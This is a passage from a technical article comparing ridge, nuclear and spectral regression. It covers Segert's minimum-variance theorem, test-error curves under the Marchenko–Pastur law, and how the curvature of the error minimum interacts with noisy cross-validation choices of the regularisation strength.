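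Under the Frobenius norm, raising q uses up the bias limit at a rate proportional to q. This rate is close to zero when q is small, so the solution shrinks every direction at least slightly. Setting (1 − q)/x = q/α gives q = α/(x + α) and a shrinkage factor of x/(x + α), which is ridge regression.

The spectral norm depends only on the largest q, so raising every smaller q to that level lowers the variance without increasing the norm. Every q therefore equals C, and each direction has the shrinkage factor 1 − C, which equals 1/(1 + α) with α = C/(1 − C). Segert reaches the same answer through von Neumann's minimax theorem.

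For other values of p, (1 − q)/x must be proportional to qᵖ⁻¹, a condition that rarely has a simple solution. In the general case, Segert proves only that the estimator shrinks along the eigenvectors of XᵀX.

| Norm of B | Estimator | Shrinkage factor at eigenvalue x | Relation between α and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (p = 1) | Nuclear regression | min(1, x/α) | Σ (1 − x/α) = C, summing over x < α |
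| Frobenius (p = 2) | Ridge regression | x/(x + α) | √(Σ α²/(x + α)²) = C |
| Spectral (p = ∞) | Spectral regression | 1/(1 + α) | α/(1 + α) = C |

The relations in the last column hold when C is smaller than the norm of the identity matrix, which is d for the nuclear norm, √d for the Frobenius norm and 1 for the spectral norm. If C is at least that large, the best estimator sets all coefficients to zero, since that has no variance and its bias matrix, −I, satisfies the limit.

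We can also write the three estimators as β̂ = Ĝ⁻¹Xᵀy, where Ĝ is XᵀX with modified eigenvalues. Nuclear regression raises every eigenvalue below α to α, ridge adds α to each eigenvalue, and spectral regression multiplies each by 1 + α.

### The three rules on one data matrix

Suppose XᵀX has eigenvalues 0.2, 1 and 2.5, and let α = 0.5.

| Eigenvalue x | Variance of least squares | Nuclear factor | Ridge factor | Spectral factor |
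|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5σ² | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 1 | σ² | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.4σ² | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Nuclear regression changes only the coefficient in the weakest direction, where least squares has most of its variance. Ridge shrinks all three coefficients, and the one in the weakest direction shrinks most. Spectral regression shrinks all three by a third, including the one that least squares already estimates well.

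The same α gives different amounts of shrinkage in the three methods. At α = 0.5 the total variances are 2.20σ² for nuclear regression, 1.13σ² for ridge and 2.84σ² for spectral regression, compared with 6.4σ² for least squares. The nuclear factor is between one and two times the ridge factor at the same α, and exactly twice it when x = α. Ridge shrinks for any positive α, whereas nuclear regression is the same as least squares until α exceeds the smallest eigenvalue. Multiplying every feature by ten multiplies the eigenvalues by 100, so the ridge and nuclear α must also be 100 times larger to give the same factors, but the spectral α stays the same.

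The next table illustrates the theorem's guarantee by comparing variances at a fixed size of B. It sets one norm at a time to 0.6 and chooses α for each estimator to match.

| Norm of B set to 0.6 | Variance, nuclear | Variance, ridge | Variance, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (sum of lost fractions) | **2.20σ²** | 2.81σ² | 4.10σ² |
| Frobenius (root of the sum of squares) | 2.20σ² | **1.95σ²** | 2.73σ² |
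| Spectral (largest lost fraction) | 2.20σ² | 1.71σ² | **1.02σ²** |

Each estimator has the lowest variance under its own norm. The nuclear column is constant because only one direction has any bias, so all three norms of B are equal. Segert plots the same comparison for eigenvalues 1, 2, …, 10 over a range of α and finds the same pattern.

The theorem can't determine which of the three to use, because each is best by a different measure of bias. The choice depends on test error, which adds the squared bias to the variance.

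### Older versions of the three estimators

None of the three shrinkage rules was new. Hoerl and Kennard proposed ridge regression in 1970 to handle correlated features. Much of the theorem also has a precedent in *Minimum variance in biased estimation* (Eldar, 2004), which gives the smallest possible variance under a limit on the Frobenius or spectral norm of the bias gradient. For a linear estimator, this gradient is B. When the data follow a linear model with Gaussian noise, ridge reaches the minimum for the Frobenius norm and uniform shrinkage reaches it for the spectral norm. Eldar's bounds also cover nonlinear estimators, which Segert's theorem does not. Segert mainly adds the nuclear case, along with a single proof for all Schatten norms that doesn't assume a shape for the noise distribution.

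Lynn, Speed and Hocking (1976) made an earlier attempt to unify these estimators in *A Class of Biased Estimators in Linear Regression*, which covers ridge, principal component regression and Stein's shrunken estimator. As Segert points out, they assume that the estimator rescales each eigenvector direction separately, which leaves d numbers to choose. Segert allows all d × N entries of L to vary and proves that separate rescaling is optimal. Segert also considers their constraints rather ad hoc, because each estimator has a different one and no common principle links them.

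**Spectral regression** is the simplest kind of shrinkage. Halving both coefficients in the two-feature example of the first section was spectral regression with α = 1. Spectral regression resembles the estimator that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961 for three or more Gaussian means. If y has d independent entries with variance σ², their estimator multiplies all of them by 1 − (d − 2)σ²/‖y‖². Its expected squared error is lower than that of the least-squares estimate, y itself, whatever the true means are. Because the factor depends on y, the James–Stein estimator isn't linear, and Segert's theorem doesn't cover it. Spectral regression with a fixed α isn't guaranteed to beat least squares, because any fixed amount of shrinkage does worse if the true coefficients are large enough.

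**Nuclear regression** is a softer form of principal component regression (PCR), which applies least squares only along directions with eigenvalues above a threshold and sets the other coefficients to zero. Nuclear regression also keeps the least-squares coefficients along the strong directions, but it multiplies the weak ones by x/α. Limiting the rank of B instead of its nuclear norm gives PCR. Under a rank limit, a small bias in a direction counts as much as a large one, so it is best to remove the variance of the weakest directions completely by deleting them.

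Kim, Fu and colleagues (2026) list the nuclear filter, min(1, x/α), as "ridge PCR" in *Principal Component Regression Dominates All Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression*. They credit it to a handbook chapter, *Linear Inverse Problems in Structural Econometrics* (Carrasco, Florens and Renault, 2007).

Kim and colleagues compare PCR with every rule whose shrinkage factor lies between 0 and 1 and never decreases as x grows, a group that includes all three of Segert's estimators. They assume a bounded signal-to-noise ratio and features that are linear mixtures of independent variables. On every problem that meets these conditions, the test error of PCR with the best threshold is at most a constant multiple of the error of any such rule. For rules that rise gradually, such as ridge and the nuclear filter, there are also problems where PCR's error is smaller by a factor that grows like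 √N.

This does not contradict the optimality of ridge, which holds on average over true coefficients with no preferred direction. Suppose instead that XᵀX has one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred eigenvalues of 0.1, that σ² = 1, and that the true coefficient is 10 in the strong direction and 0 in the others. Suppose also that new points vary in the same way as the training data. Up to a common factor, the test error is then 101 for least squares and, with the best α for each method, about 50 for spectral regression, 12 for ridge and 2.0 for nuclear regression. PCR has an error of 1, because it deletes the hundred useless directions and keeps the useful one intact. Ridge cannot suppress the noise in the weak directions without also shrinking the strong coefficient.

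PCR does worse than ridge, however, by the measure in Segert's theorem. Fessler and Hero compared the two on a deblurring problem with 64 unknowns, where PCR is called truncated SVD. For a given size of the bias gradient, ridge reached the minimum variance and PCR did not. That comparison does not account for where the signal lies, while Kim and colleagues judge PCR on each signal separately, with the best threshold for it.

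### Limits of the theorem

Segert assumes that XᵀX is invertible, which rules out having more features than training examples. If d > N, there is always a direction v with Xv = 0. Then Bv = −v for every linear estimator, so the spectral norm of B is at least 1. Setting all coefficients to zero gives a norm of 1 with no variance, so the spectral problem has no useful solution. The nuclear and ridge problems can still be solved, because the lost fraction has to be 1 in the directions with zero eigenvalue and the argument above still works in the remaining directions. Segert therefore leaves spectral regression out of the one experiment that can have more features than examples.

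At C = 0 the theorem is weaker than the classical Gauss–Markov theorem. Gauss–Markov states that least squares has the lowest variance among unbiased linear estimators for every linear combination of the coefficients, and therefore for the prediction at any given point. Segert's version covers only the sum of the coefficients' variances, though Segert regards the difference as a technicality.

With a positive C, no estimator could achieve more than the weaker result in general. For example, with the eigenvalues 0.2, 1 and 2.5 again and a nuclear-norm limit of 0.6, nuclear regression puts all the bias in the weakest direction. This cuts the variance there from 5σ² to 0.8σ² and gives a total variance of 2.20σ². An estimator that put all the bias in the middle direction would have a total variance of 5.56σ², but its variance in that direction would be 0.16σ², against σ² for nuclear regression.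 No single estimator has the lowest variance in both directions, so comparing estimators requires a choice of how to weight the directions. The plain sum of the variances is the natural choice when test error weights all directions equally, as in the Gaussian model.

The theorem also takes C, and therefore α, as given. In practice, cross-validation picks α using the labels, so the whole procedure is no longer linear in y. The theorem still applies to each fixed α, but it guarantees nothing about the estimator with the cross-validated α.

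## Depth and curvature of the test-error curve

Ridge, nuclear and spectral regression turn the regularisation strength α into different sets of shrinkage factors, so each has its own curve of test error against α. In the Gaussian model, one formula gives all three curves using only the noise variance σ², the average squared coefficient β² and the distribution of the eigenvalues of XᵀX.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

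In the Gaussian model, every eigenvalue of XᵀX would be 1 with unlimited data. When d is comparable to N, the eigenvalues instead follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur derived in 1967. For γ < 1 its density is

p(x) = √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2πγx), where x₋ = (1 − √γ)² and x₊ = (1 + √γ)²,

for x between x₋ and x₊, and zero elsewhere. Write μ for this distribution, so that ∫g(x)dμ(x) is the average of g over the eigenvalues. The average of x is 1, the average of x² is 1 + γ and the average of 1/x is 1/(1 − γ).

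With 1,000 features and 2,500 training examples, γ is 0.4 and the eigenvalues run from 0.135 to 2.66. Their density peaks near 0.26. About 280 eigenvalues lie below 0.5, about 570 lie below 1, and only about 36 exceed 2.3. The average eigenvalue is 1, but the many small eigenvalues raise the average of their reciprocals to 1.67, so a least-squares coefficient has an average variance of 1.67σ².

### From eigenvalues to test error

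Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue x, the estimator multiplies the least-squares coefficient by a shrinkage factor s. On average this removes a fraction 1 − s of the true coefficient, which adds (1 − s)² times the squared true coefficient to the error. It also multiplies the least-squares noise by s, so the variance is s²σ²/x.

The eigenvectors of a Gaussian data matrix point in random directions, so the squared true coefficient along them averages β² whatever the direction of β₀. New data points have features of variance 1/N, so the test error is the sum over all d directions divided by N, which equals γ times the average over directions. Segert writes the shrinkage factor as s = x/f and obtains

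Err(α) = γ ∫ [β²(1 − x/f)² + σ²x/f²] dμ(x),

where f is x + α for ridge regression, max(x, α) for nuclear regression and x(1 + α) for spectral regression.

For spectral regression, the integral reduces to γ(β²α² + σ²/(1 − γ))/(1 + α)². The nuclear curve is constant when α is below the smallest eigenvalue and quadratic in 1/α when α is above the largest. Between the two, Segert's expression involves Appell's hypergeometric function, a special function of two variables, but integrating numerically is easier.

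This table gives the three curves for γ = 0.4 and σ = β = 1.

| α | Ridge | Nuclear | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.244 | 0.440 | 0.341 |
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.298 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.239 | 0.235 | 0.252 |
| 4 | 0.282 | 0.260 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.325 | 0.315 | 0.324 |
| ∞ | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

All three curves start at the error of least squares, γσ²/(1 − γ), and end at the error of the all-zero model, γβ². The ridge curve falls fastest and reaches its minimum first.

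### Why ridge has the deepest minimum

The integrand contains a separate error for each eigenvalue, so one can ask for the best shrinkage factor at each eigenvalue without choosing an estimator first. The error at eigenvalue x is β²(1 − s)² + σ²s²/x. Setting its derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s = β²/(β² + σ²/x) = x/(x + σ²/β²).

This is the ridge factor with α = σ²/β². A single ridge regression therefore shrinks optimally at every eigenvalue, so no estimator that shrinks by a fixed function of the eigenvalue can have a lower test error in this model. Segert reaches the same conclusion by differentiating the integral with respect to the function f.

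The ridge curve also has its minimum at this α whatever the eigenvalues are. Differentiating Err with respect to α gives

2γ(β²α − σ²) ∫ x/(x + α)³ dμ(x).

The integral is positive, so the curve falls until α reaches the noise-to-signal ratio r = σ²/β² and rises afterwards. At α = r, the error at each eigenvalue x simplifies to σ²/(x + r), and the depth of the minimum is γσ² times the average of 1/(x + r). For γ = 0.4 and σ = β = 1, the depth is 0.220.

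By the same calculation, any rule that uses a factor s instead of the best factor s* adds (β² + σ²/x)(s − s*)² to the error at that eigenvalue.

### The other two minima

Spectral regression shrinks every least-squares coefficient by the same factor, so its test error depends on the variance of least squares only through the average. The derivative of the test error with respect to α is 2γ(β²α − σ²/(1 − γ))/(1 + α)³, so the minimum is at α = r/(1 − γ). This is larger than ridge's optimal α because the single factor must also control the noise in the weakest directions. At γ = 0.4 and r = 1, the minimum is at α = 1.67, where every coefficient shrinks to 0.375 of its least-squares value.

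For nuclear regression, moving α changes only the directions with eigenvalues below α. The derivative of the curve is zero when

α = r + ∫x² dμ(x) / ∫x dμ(x), with both integrals over x < α.

The ratio of integrals is the average of the eigenvalues below α, each weighted by its own value. Because α appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved numerically. At γ = 0.4 and r = 1, the solution is α = 2.30 and the weighted average is 1.30.

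At α = 2.30, about 96% of the eigenvalues lie below the threshold, so nuclear regression shrinks nearly every coefficient. If r is at least 2√γ, the minimum is at α = r + 1 + γ and the threshold is at or above the largest eigenvalue. Every factor is then x/α, so the estimate is Xᵀy/α. One step of gradient descent from zero gives the same estimate with the right step size. When the noise is high enough, the nuclear estimator therefore no longer leaves the strong directions unshrunk, which is its most distinctive feature.

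The three minima for γ = 0.4 and σ = β = 1 are as follows.

| Estimator | α at minimum | Test error | Compared with ridge | Second derivative | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1.00 | 0.220 | | 0.094 | 0.307 |
| Nuclear | 2.30 | 0.233 | +5.9% | 0.037 | 0.191 |
| Spectral | 1.67 | 0.250 | +13.7% | 0.042 | 0.205 |

Ridge has the deepest and sharpest minimum. The nuclear minimum is about 6% shallower than ridge's, and the second derivative there is 61% lower. Spectral regression is worse than nuclear regression on both depth and curvature here.

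The next table shows how the extra error varies by eigenvalue. At three eigenvalues, it gives each estimator's factor, with α set to minimise that estimator's test error, and how much its error exceeds ridge's before averaging and multiplying by γ.

| Eigenvalue | Ridge factor | Nuclear factor | Spectral factor | Error added by nuclear | Error added by spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.375 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
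| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.375 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2.5 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Spectral regression loses the most accuracy in the weak directions, where it keeps more than twice as much of the noisy coefficient as it should. Nuclear regression closely matches the ridge factors except near the top of the spectrum, where there are few eigenvalues.

### Why the nuclear minimum is flatter

The second derivative of the ridge curve at its minimum is 2γβ² ∫x/(x + r)³ dμ(x). For spectral regression it is 2γβ²/(1 + α)³, and for nuclear regression with a threshold above the whole spectrum it is 2γβ²/α³, where α is its value at the minimum. Each expression has a cubed denominator that grows with α, so a minimum at a larger α tends to be flatter.

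Nuclear regression's minimum is never sharper than ridge's, whatever the eigenvalues are. The proof compares the two second derivatives.

1. Let A be the integral of x over the eigenvalues below the nuclear threshold α. The second derivative of the nuclear curve at its minimum is 2γβ²(A − rαp(α))/α³, which is at most 2γβ²A/α³.
2. The minimum satisfies α = r + x̄, where x̄ is the size-weighted average of the eigenvalues below α.
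3. The function 1/u³ is convex, so the size-weighted average of 1/(x + r)³ over those eigenvalues is at least 1/(x̄ + r)³, which is 1/α³.
4. The part of the ridge integral below α is therefore at least A/α³, and the eigenvalues above α can only add to it.

The comparison uses α rather than its logarithm. Changing the unit of the features doesn't affect the comparison between ridge and nuclear regression, because their α values rescale together. The spectral α does not rescale, so whether spectral regression looks flatter than ridge depends partly on the units of the data.

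### Segert's comparison across noise levels

Segert computed the depth and curvature of all three minima for five noise levels and four aspect ratios, with β = 1. For each curve, Segert evaluated the error formula at 500 values of α, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 100,000, and took the lowest error as the depth. To estimate the curvature, Segert fitted a quadratic to the lowest point and the five points on either side, which cover values of α within about 20% of the minimum.

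In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the percentage by which the minimum is higher than ridge's, and the second is the percentage difference in κ. Since κ is the square root of the second derivative, a κ that is 50% lower means a second derivative that is 75% lower.

Nuclear regression compared with ridge:

| γ | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 | σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
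| 0.2 | +12.3 / −49.8 | +3.9 / −12.3 | +0.7 / −7.2 | +0.2 / −0.3 | +0.1 / −3.0 |
| 0.4 | +12.7 / −51.3 | +5.9 / −39.3 | +1.2 / −6.0 | +0.3 / −2.0 | +0.1 / +3.9 |
| 0.6 | +11.7 / −53.5 | +6.3 / −46.1 | +1.6 / −14.7 | +0.4 / −3.9 | +0.1 / −0.3 |
| 0.8 | +10.0 / −53.8 | +6.1 / −49.0 | +1.8 / −14.3 | +0.5 / −5.8 | +0.2 / −4.5 |

Spectral regression compared with ridge:

| γ | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 | σ = 2.5 |
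|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +4.3 / −18.8 | +5.8 / −15.3 | +4.6 / −17.8 | +3.4 / −20.7 | +2.5 / −22.7 |
| 0.4 | +12.3 / −33.5 | +13.7 / −33.7 | +10.1 / −39.3 | +7.1 / −44.1 | +5.1 / −47.0 |
| 0.6 | +27.8 / −49.2 | +24.6 / −54.2 | +16.5 / −61.4 | +11.2 / −66.3 | +7.9 / −68.9 |
| 0.8 | +61.2 / −69.3 | +39.8 / −78.9 | +24.2 / −84.2 | +15.7 / −85.6 | +10.8 / −87.1 |

Segert describes the nuclear minima as nearly as deep as ridge's, within a few percentage points, and often much flatter. Both are true in the table, but rarely in the same cell. Where nuclear regression's κ is about half of ridge's, its minimum is 6% to 13% higher. Where its minimum is within 1% of ridge's, its κ is at most 7% lower. Nuclear regression is flatter mainly at low noise, where its minimum is also furthest above ridge's.

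At γ = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, the nuclear curve has a second derivative of about 0.15 at its minimum, compared with about 0.67 for ridge. It is flatter because the minimum is at about 0.75, in the middle of the spectrum, where 57% of the coefficients keep their least-squares values. A small change in α affects only the other 43%, which are the weakest directions, so test error changes little. But leaving so many coefficients unshrunk also reduces accuracy, since even a strong direction benefits from a little shrinkage.

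At σ = 2 the threshold is above the whole spectrum. The nuclear factor is x/5.4 and the ridge factor is x/(x + 4). They are equal at x = 1.4 and similar elsewhere. From the smallest eigenvalue to the largest, the nuclear factor rises from 0.025 to 0.49 and the ridge factor from 0.03 to 0.40. Because the factors are so similar, the two estimators have similar test-error curves.

The curvature of spectral regression, by contrast, depends mostly on the aspect ratio and keeps falling as γ rises. At γ = 0.8 and σ = 2.5 its κ is 87% below ridge's, the lowest in either table. Its minimum is at α = 31, where it multiplies every coefficient by about 0.03. Its test error there is 0.775, compared with 0.800 for the all-zero model and 0.699 for ridge at its minimum. The curve is flat because the fitted coefficients are close to zero and barely depend on the data, so small changes in α have little effect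 on them.

One cell in the nuclear table, at γ = 0.4 and σ = 2.5, has a higher κ than ridge, which is impossible by the proof above. Evaluating the second derivatives directly gives a κ about 2% lower than ridge's. The small differences in κ at high noise are therefore within the error of the numerical method, and only the large ones are meaningful. The depths match direct calculation to the last digit in the cells checked here, including the 5.9% and 13.7% in the worked example.

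### A different set of eigenvalues

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes features that are independent and equally variable, which real features seldom are. To test whether the pattern depends on it, Segert built a second model with eigenvalues of any chosen distribution ν between 0 and 1. In this model the features are exactly uncorrelated in the training data, so XᵀX is diagonal, and new data vary in the same directions as the training data, up to random multiplicative noise that averages out. The price is that the training examples are no longer independent of each other. The error formula becomes

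Err(α) = γ ∫ [β²x(1 − x/f)² + σ²x²/f²] dν(x).

This is the earlier integrand multiplied by x, since directions with more variance now matter more for prediction. Multiplying the whole error at an eigenvalue by x doesn't change the best shrinkage there, so ridge with α = σ²/β² still has the deepest minimum. The aspect ratio γ also multiplies the whole curve, so the percentages don't depend on it.

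Segert used power-law densities proportional to x^(g−1) because many real covariance matrices have roughly this form. A small g puts many eigenvalues close to zero, and a large g moves them towards 1. This table gives Segert's results for the smallest and largest g, in the same format as before.

| σ | Nuclear, g = 0.5 | Nuclear, g = 2 | Spectral, g = 0.5 | Spectral, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
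| 0.25 | +12.3 / −70.7 | +9.7 / −83.9 | +26.0 / −62.8 | +1.9 / −35.7 |
| 0.5 | +12.3 / −58.5 | +8.7 / −25.2 | +28.0 / −57.6 | +3.7 / −31.5 |
| 0.75 | +3.1 / −8.5 | +2.2 / −5.6 | +22.2 / −60.4 | +4.0 / −30.9 |
| 1 | +1.0 / −7.0 | +0.7 / −0.7 | +16.5 / −66.2 | +3.5 / −31.6 |

Nuclear regression behaves much as in the Gaussian model. Its minimum is much flatter than ridge's only at low noise, where it is also about 10% higher. Spectral regression changes more. When g is 2, most eigenvalues are of similar size, and a single shrinkage factor suits them all fairly well. For this g, at σ = 0.5, the spectral minimum is both deeper and flatter than the nuclear one. Nuclear regression offers the better trade-off between depth and flatness in most of the Gaussian table, but it does not always do so here.

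Segert's simulations also matched the predicted curves closely in this model, which supports the formulas for the average curve. The curve for a single data set can deviate from the average, and someone choosing α has only one data set.

### When ridge is not the deepest

Ridge has the deepest minimum in both of Segert's models because the signal's expected squared coefficient is the same, β², in every direction of the data, so the best factor depends only on the eigenvalue and on r. Several papers from 2026 cover signals without this symmetry.

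Stark, Köstenberger and Dörnemann (2026), in *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures*, give an exact condition for ridge to be optimal, for features with any covariance matrix Σ and a fixed vector of true coefficients β₀. They compare all estimators whose shrinkage factor at eigenvalue x is x times a continuous function of x, in the limit where d and N grow together. Ridge is optimal among these estimators exactly when, for every positive variance, the directions with that variance hold the same share of the squared length of β₀ as their share of all positive-variance directions. Ridge then attains the lowest error at α = σ²/β², with β² averaged over the positive-variance directions. If the condition fails, no choice of α makes ridge optimal.

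For example, suppose half of the features have variance 1 and the other half have variance 4. Ridge is optimal if each half accounts for half of the squared length of β₀, regardless of how the signal is arranged within each half. If all of the signal is in the high-variance half, some other continuous rule beats ridge at every α. In Segert's Gaussian model all the variances are equal, so the condition holds for every β₀. The theorem also assumes some regularity conditions, including that the positive variances are bounded away from zero.

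Stark and colleagues give a similar condition for the minimum-norm interpolating solution when there are more features than training examples. This solution can match the best continuous rule only if the labels contain no noise and the signal meets the same requirement as for ridge. With noisy labels, interpolation may still predict well, as in benign overfitting, but some shrinkage would predict better.

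A finite number of features makes the result for ridge more delicate. Vasilaky and Vasilaky (2026), in *Spectral Regularization Beyond Ridge Regression*, study the shrinkage factor

1 − (α/(α + x))^η,

which is ridge when η = 1. If the squared true coefficients are equal along all eigenvectors of XᵀX, ridge minimises the error in every direction separately. If they are not, ridge is almost never the best member of this family. For all vectors of true coefficients except a set of measure zero, a small change in η from 1 lowers the expected squared distance to β₀, even after choosing the best α for ridge. This holds whenever XᵀX has at least two different eigenvalues and the best ridge α is positive and finite.

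Raising η helps if the squared coefficients increase with the eigenvalue, and lowering it helps if they decrease. Intuitively, a larger η keeps more of the directions with large eigenvalues, which helps more when those directions hold most of the signal.

This does not conflict with Segert's result, because the eigenvectors in the Gaussian model are random. The squared coefficients along them therefore fluctuate around β² without a trend, and the possible gain vanishes as d grows. Vasilaky and Vasilaky also warn that the guarantee assumes the best values of α and η. Estimating a second parameter from noisy data adds variance, which can cancel a small gain.

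When the symmetry fails, how much ridge loses depends on the problem. Lu and colleagues approximated the best possible filter in 23 simulated settings and compared several estimators with it. The table shows four settings with 1,000 training examples and 1,500 features. They chose the regularisation for ridge and principal component regression (PCR) by cross-validation. The "fitted filter" column shows their own method, which fits a polynomial filter to the leave-one-out error.

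| Setting | Ridge | PCR | Fitted filter | Best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variances equal, signal in random directions | 1.265 | 1.558 | 1.274 | 1.258 |
| One direction of variance 3 holds all the signal | 0.766 | 0.734 | 0.551 | 0.543 |
| Four strong directions, signal only in the second and third | 0.747 | 0.580 | 0.299 | 0.293 |
| Variances and signal both fall as power laws | 0.389 | 0.235 | 0.174 | 0.158 |

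In the first setting ridge is the best filter, and its error is 0.6% above the minimum because α has to be chosen from the data. In the third, ridge's error is about two and a half times the lowest possible. The fitted filter's error is within a few per cent of the best filter's in the first three settings and within about 10% in the fourth, so most of the gain is possible without knowing β₀ or Σ.

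In the second and third settings the best filters have shapes that none of Segert's three estimators can produce. Ridge and PCR have factors that never decrease with the eigenvalue and never exceed 1. In the second setting the best shrinkage factor reaches about 1.3 at the top of the spectrum, so it enlarges the least-squares coefficient. The leading eigenvector of XᵀX points only roughly along the direction that holds the signal, so part of the signal falls in other directions, where the filter shrinks it. Enlarging the leading coefficient compensates for some of that loss. In the third setting the largest eigenvalue belongs to a direction without signal, so the best factor is smaller there than at the next two eigenvalues.

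Even among rules with those two properties, ridge can be far from the best. Kim and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99% over the training features, tuned PCR is never worse than any of these rules by more than a constant factor. The constant depends on how large the signal may be relative to the noise.

In Segert's Gaussian model, where ridge is optimal, PCR with the best threshold, r, has at most twice the error of ridge, but it can come fairly close to that. PCR adds σ²/x to the error for each direction it keeps and β² for each direction it deletes, and the best threshold gives the smaller of the two. Ridge adds their product divided by their sum, which is always at least half of the smaller one.

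At γ = 0.4 and σ = β = 1, PCR's best threshold is 1, where its test error is 0.342, 55% above ridge's. If one treats the threshold as PCR's regularisation strength, the second derivative of its test error at the minimum is 0.19, twice ridge's. A less accurate estimator therefore need not have a flatter minimum.

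## How a noisy choice of regularisation strength turns curvature into test error

Ridge regression has the lowest minimum test error in the Gaussian model, but an α chosen from data usually misses the minimum. The resulting increase in test error depends on how fast the error curve rises around the minimum, so a flat minimum could help.

### Cross-validation step by step

The standard way to choose α is K-fold cross-validation, which Bandeira and colleagues set out for ridge regression.

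1. Split the N training examples into K groups of about equal size, called folds.
2. Take one candidate value of α, fit the model on all folds but one, and compute its average squared error on the fold left out.
3. Repeat for each fold and average the K errors. This average is the score of that α.
4. Repeat for every candidate, keep the α with the lowest score, and refit the model with it on all N examples.

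Cross-validation with three folds and nine candidate regularisation strengths takes 27 fits and a final refit. It doesn't require σ² or β² to be known, and it works for almost any estimator. Stein's unbiased risk estimate, an analytic alternative, often has less variance and uses the whole data set for fitting, but it assumes Gaussian noise with a known variance.

When cross-validation tries only a few regularisation strengths, where they fall can matter more than the shape of either test-error curve. Segert uses nine values from 0.0001 to 1,000,000, each about 18 times the one before. Only two of these, 0.56 and 10, are near the minima in the previous section. In the example with γ = 0.4 and σ = β = 1, the lowest ridge error on this grid is 0.236, at α = 0.56, and the lowest nuclear error is 0.330, at α = 10. If every value is multiplied by 3.6, so that one of them is about 2, nuclear regression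 has the lower error, 0.235 against 0.239 for ridge.

The scores are also noisy. Suppose we score the ridge fits for α = 1 and α = 2 in the same example on 100 fresh data points. Their true errors are 0.220 and 0.239, a gap of about 0.02. Label noise shifts both scores together, so most of it cancels in the comparison. But the two fits make slightly different predictions, so the difference between their scores still has a standard deviation of about 0.03. As a result, α = 2 would score better than α = 1 roughly a quarter of the time.

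The fits in step 2 also use fewer examples than the final one, which can change the best α. With three folds, γ rises from 0.4 to 0.6 during tuning. Ridge is unaffected because its best α is σ²/β² for any number of examples. In the example, the best α for nuclear regression drops a little, from 2.30 to about 2.1. For spectral regression it more than doubles, from 1.67 to 3.75, so even perfect scores would lead to a test error of 0.279 instead of 0.250.

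### A rule of thumb for the cost of a miss

Segert gives a rough formula that links these misses to curvature. It approximates the error curve near its minimum by the parabola m + ½κ²t², where m is the minimum error, κ² is the second derivative and t is the distance from the best α. It assumes that someone tries n values of α drawn uniformly from within δ of the best one, sees the exact test error of each, and keeps the α with the lowest error.

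1. A single draw lands farther than t from the minimum with probability 1 − t/δ.
2. All n draws land farther than t with probability (1 − t/δ)ⁿ.
3. The squared distance of the nearest draw therefore averages ∫₀^δ 2t(1 − t/δ)ⁿ dt = 2δ²/((n + 1)(n + 2)).
4. Multiplying by ½κ² gives the average cost of the miss.

The expected test error is therefore

m + κ²δ²/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

The added test error is κ²δ²/6 for one draw, κ²δ²/12 for two and κ²δ²/110 for nine. An estimator with a shallower but flatter minimum can have lower test error if δ is large and the number of draws n is small. As n grows, the curvature term vanishes and only the depth of the minimum matters.

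Segert calls the rule very rough and says it leaves out the noise in the scores. It covers only the error from having few candidates.

### Testing the rule on ridge and nuclear regression

In the example with γ = 0.4, the minimum test error is 0.013 higher for nuclear regression than for ridge, but the second derivative at the minimum is smaller, at 0.037 compared with 0.094 for ridge. Setting the two expected errors equal gives the δ above which nuclear regression has the lower expected error.

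| Values tried | Cost of the miss | Break-even δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | κ²δ²/6 | 1.16 |
| 2 | κ²δ²/12 | 1.64 |
| 3 | κ²δ²/20 | 2.1 |
| 9 | κ²δ²/110 | 5.0 |

Ridge's best α in this example is 1, so a δ above 1 would include negative values of α, which nobody in this setting would try. The parabola therefore stops being meaningful before δ is large enough for nuclear regression to match ridge. By this rule, ridge does better at every usable δ, even with a single draw.

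The exact curves give a different result from the parabolas. For one draw with δ = 1, α falls between 0 and 2 for ridge and between 1.30 and 3.30 for nuclear regression. The table compares the expected errors under the parabolas with the averages of the exact curves.

| | Parabola | Exact curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.236 | 0.259 |
| Nuclear | 0.239 | 0.240 |

Nuclear regression does better on the exact curves because ridge turns into least squares as α approaches 0, where its error is 0.667, while the parabola gives only 0.267. The nuclear curve is also steep at small α, but its minimum lies further from that region. This distance protects nuclear regression in this case, and the second derivative at the minimum doesn't measure it.

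Even this result depends on giving both estimators the same δ. A miss of 1 is as large as ridge's best α but less than half of nuclear regression's, so the comparison also depends on whether a miss is measured in absolute terms or relative to the best α.

### Searching over several settings at once

The rule of thumb covers one setting, α, but training a neural network requires choosing many such settings, called hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the strength of several kinds of regularisation. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) extends the same reasoning to random search, which tries randomly drawn combinations of hyperparameters and keeps the best.

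If the expected score is quadratic near the best combination of hyperparameters, the combinations that score within ε of the optimum fill an ellipsoid whose volume grows as ε^(d*/2). The exponent depends on d*, the effective number of hyperparameters, which is the number of directions in which the score has any curvature. The chance that a random draw scores within ε of the optimum grows at the same rate.

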